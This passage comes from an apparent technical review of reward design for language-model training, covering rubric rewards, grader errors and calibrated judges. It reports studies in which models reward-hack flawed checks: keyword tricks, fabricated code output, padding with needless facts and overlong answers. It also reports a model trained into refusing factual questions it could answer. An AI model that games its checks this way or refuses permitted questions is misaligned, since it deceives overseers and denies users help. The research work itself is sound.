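| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model trained with the rules scored clearly higher on F1 than the one trained with human labels, but its 1.3-point lead over the model without safety training is within the noise. Safety training had a much clearer effect on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where 69.3% of replies were safe without it, 96.0% with the rules and 99.8% with human labels. The model trained with the rules was therefore slightly less safe than the one trained with human labels, but it made far fewer needless refusals.

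The result depended on an accurate grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

### A sum or an all-must-pass reward

Later work gives each prompt its own list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the criteria and marks each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The usual reward adds up the weights of the criteria a reply meets and divides by the total weight. An all-must-pass reward uses the any-flag rule, so it is 1 if the reply meets every criterion and 0 if it fails even one.

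Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and each check is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. One reply meets all ten criteria and another meets nine.

| | Meets all ten | Meets nine |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, sum | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Average reward, all-must-pass | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Independent errors partly cancel in the sum, so the perfect reply's score has a standard deviation of 0.07. With the all-must-pass reward, a single error reduces the perfect reply's reward to zero, which happens 40% of the time with ten criteria (1 − 0.95^10) and 79% of the time with thirty. But the all-must-pass reward leaves a much larger gap between the two replies, and with ten criteria the two rewards are about equally good at telling them apart. Counting ties as half, the sum ranks the perfect reply higher 81% of the time, and the all-must-pass reward does so 78% of the time.

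The sum has the same weakness as LiteLLM's weighted average, even if every check is right. Suppose four of the ten criteria for a medical question concern the decision to seek emergency care, three concern follow-up and three concern general advice. Reply A meets all four emergency criteria, two on follow-up and one on advice. Reply B leaves out the emergency referral but meets the other three emergency criteria, two on follow-up and all three on advice. The sum gives A 0.7 and B 0.8, because three easy passes on general advice outweigh the missing referral. The all-must-pass reward gives both zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. If a group's points count only when every criterion in the group is met, A correctly ranks above B, with 0.4 against 0.3.

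Grouping also changes which criterion is most worth improving. In the sum, a 10-point rise in the chance of meeting any one criterion adds 0.01 to the expected reward. Suppose the model meets three of the emergency criteria 90% of the time each and the fourth 20% of the time, independently. With grouping, a 10-point rise on the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.029, while the same rise on one of the other three adds only 0.4 × 0.9² × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006.

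*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards at Meta by training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The table gives the share of replies that met every criterion.

| Reward | Complex requests | Multi-turn | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-must-pass | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |

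The all-must-pass reward did better on average, but the test counts a reply only if it meets every criterion, which favours a reward that does the same. The summed reward did 8 points better on multi-turn conversations but left the model worse at complex requests than it was before training. Because the results differ so much between types of task, the average is weak evidence for either reward.

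*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the trade-off between criteria directly by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, with a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward. The model's score on detailed rubrics for a set of health questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

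None of the changes tested brought the second score back to 54.1. Requiring groups of criteria to pass together, without changing their wording, raised it to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Cutting answer length by 42% recovered almost nothing. Giving groups partial credit or having the judge score the whole list at once worked about as well as strict grouping, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Using a single all-must-pass group also did as well on the physicians' criteria, but in about two thirds of its sampled sets, every reply got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

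A middle design is a weighted sum with a veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a response confirmed to fall into a listed pitfall loses the credit for everything else. A veto like this would also block the response that reveals a password in the LiteLLM example.

### Why the average error rate misleads

A check's error rate on a fixed set of replies is a poor guide to its effect in training, because training changes which replies the check evaluates. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt in 99.9% of replies and uses a trick in the other 0.1%. The check approves 60% of honest attempts, always correctly, and 90% of tricks, always wrongly. Wrong approvals then make up only 0.09% of its verdicts.

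In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of reply by its approval rate and rescales the frequencies to total 100%. The odds of a trick grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 per round. After 17 rounds, half of all replies are tricks, and after 30 rounds, 99.5% are. Over those 30 rounds, the approval rate rises from 60% to 90%, while the share of correct replies falls from 60% to 0.3%.

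Averaging several checks helps only if different tricks fool different checks. A trick that fools one of five checks raises the average score by at most 0.2, but one that fools all five can raise it by 1. The largest error the checks share therefore matters more than their average error rate, because training favours the second trick even if it is too rare to have much effect on any check's average.

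In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect check of arithmetic answers. Random errors only slowed training. When the check approved any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving too early. When the check approved any answer containing "python", the model wrote code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The check's error rate at the start did not predict which of these outcomes would follow. A review of such studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), also concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency.

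*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where software can compute the true reward exactly. A model had to name the facts that explained an access decision. One flawed check tested whether the named facts were sufficient but did not penalise irrelevant ones. Trained on this check, the model learned to name eight facts where three were enough. The check's score reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871.

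### Wrong approvals by rubric graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured this effect with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the grader newly counted as met. They classed the credit for a criterion as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

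| Grader and subject | Wrong approvals before training, share of all verdicts | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no trend |

The two columns have different denominators, so the jump from 10.3% to 39% is not an effect of training. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence, but it may partly reflect a slowdown in real progress. If the model has little left to learn, fewer new credits are correct, so random grader errors make up a larger share of new credits. Other results do point to a real problem. The weak grader's scores kept rising after the three reference models' scores had levelled off. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader lost a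 quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the reply met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the grader assumed something the reply never said, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. Combining these two graders would probably leave many of the errors in place.

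Even a perfect grader can only check what the rubric lists. On the medical questions, judges given the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded replies for including something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

### An error that five judges share

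Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judges approved it and 0 if they rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. With a strict cut-off, the judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

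Only 12 of the 750 training questions were about former capitals that Llama-3.1-8B could already name. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, on questions that were not in the training set. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it still had most of the answers.

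A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on it refused to answer for 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. In Kohli's experiment, shared errors limited how much a vote could help. Here the model also generalized from those errors to cases the judges would not have rejected. Llama refused to answer for at least 62% of the former capitals whose answers its own judge would have accepted.

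A developer cannot detect errors of this kind from the training record alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this for wrong approvals in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The rewards, probabilities and updates are the same whether all approved replies are correct or some are wrong. The developer therefore needs true labels for at least some approved replies, and has to keep collecting them because the replies change during training.

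### Calibrated probabilities as a reward

The rewards so far mostly treat a check's answer as a plain yes or no, or use its raw probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, correct the probability first. They use a 26-billion-parameter model that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each, somewhat like Jev. It reads a mathematics problem and a solution, and judges whether the final answer is correct without seeing the right answer. The researchers ask with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities to get p, and compute the reward

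r = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·z + b))), where z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

They fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept both fixed. A p of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. If four answers to a problem score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.5. Training pushes each answer up or down by its difference from that average (+0.4, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.3), so a doubtful approval has less influence than a confident one.

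The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with different rewards and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH dataset:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same base model and calibration method | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% |
| Known right answers | 76.9% |

Training with the reward worked about as well as training with the known answers. The reward's ECE on the model's own answers during training was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge, and there was no sign that the model increasingly exploited it. But its 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge is within the noise, so the experiment does not show that better calibration produced a better model. The experiment also used only one small model, one run per reward, and mathematics alone.

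Calibration was worse on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were right. Test accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the known answers.

The correction fitted on mathematics also lowered the ECE in four other domains, but scores on code remained poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.142. Of the code answers that the model originally scored above 0.9, only 74% were right. A hundred labelled code answers brought the ECE down to 0.090. The judge reads code without running it, so it misses some failures that a test would find.

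### When every step has to be right

A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested checks of individual steps. On 3,400 human-labelled solutions, their model located the first error with an average F1 of 77.2%, 5 points above a dedicated step-checking model with 7 billion parameters. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. Calibrating their model on 100 labelled solutions cut the ECE of its step probabilities from 0.073 to 0.011. The smaller model reached 0.012 with the same labels, so their model's advantage was in ranking steps.

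A proof or calculation is sound only if every step is. Let p_k be the probability that step k is right, given that all earlier steps are. The probability that the whole solution is right is then the product p_1·p_2·…·p_n, and this does not require the steps' errors to be independent. Suppose four steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Now suppose the model adds six trivial steps, each with a probability of 0.99:

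| Combination | Four steps | With six trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.34 |

An average rewards padding, as the weighted sum did with medical advice. Padding doesn't change the minimum and slightly lowers the product. If a check instead judges each step separately, without assuming that earlier steps are right, the product is correct only if the errors are independent. Without independence, the four probabilities allow the probability that the whole solution is right to be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.50, which is the minimum of the four.

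For training on hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor give partial credit for the expected share of steps before the first error. In the four-step example, the first error is at step 2 with probability 0.09, at step 3 with probability 0.405 and at step 4 with probability 0.04. There is no error with probability 0.36. The expected share is 0.09 × ¼ + 0.405 × ½ + 0.04 × ¾ + 0.36, or about 0.62. Partial credit distinguishes a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one when every final answer is wrong. Using it alongside the known answers raised accuracy from 75.3% to 75.7%, which was well within the noise.

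Multiplying step scores compounds overconfidence, as it does with checks for different rules. If twenty steps each score 0.98, their product is 0.67, but the correct product is 0.53 if each score is too high by 0.011, and only 0.14 if each is too high by 0.073. The minimum score is off by no more than the error in one score.
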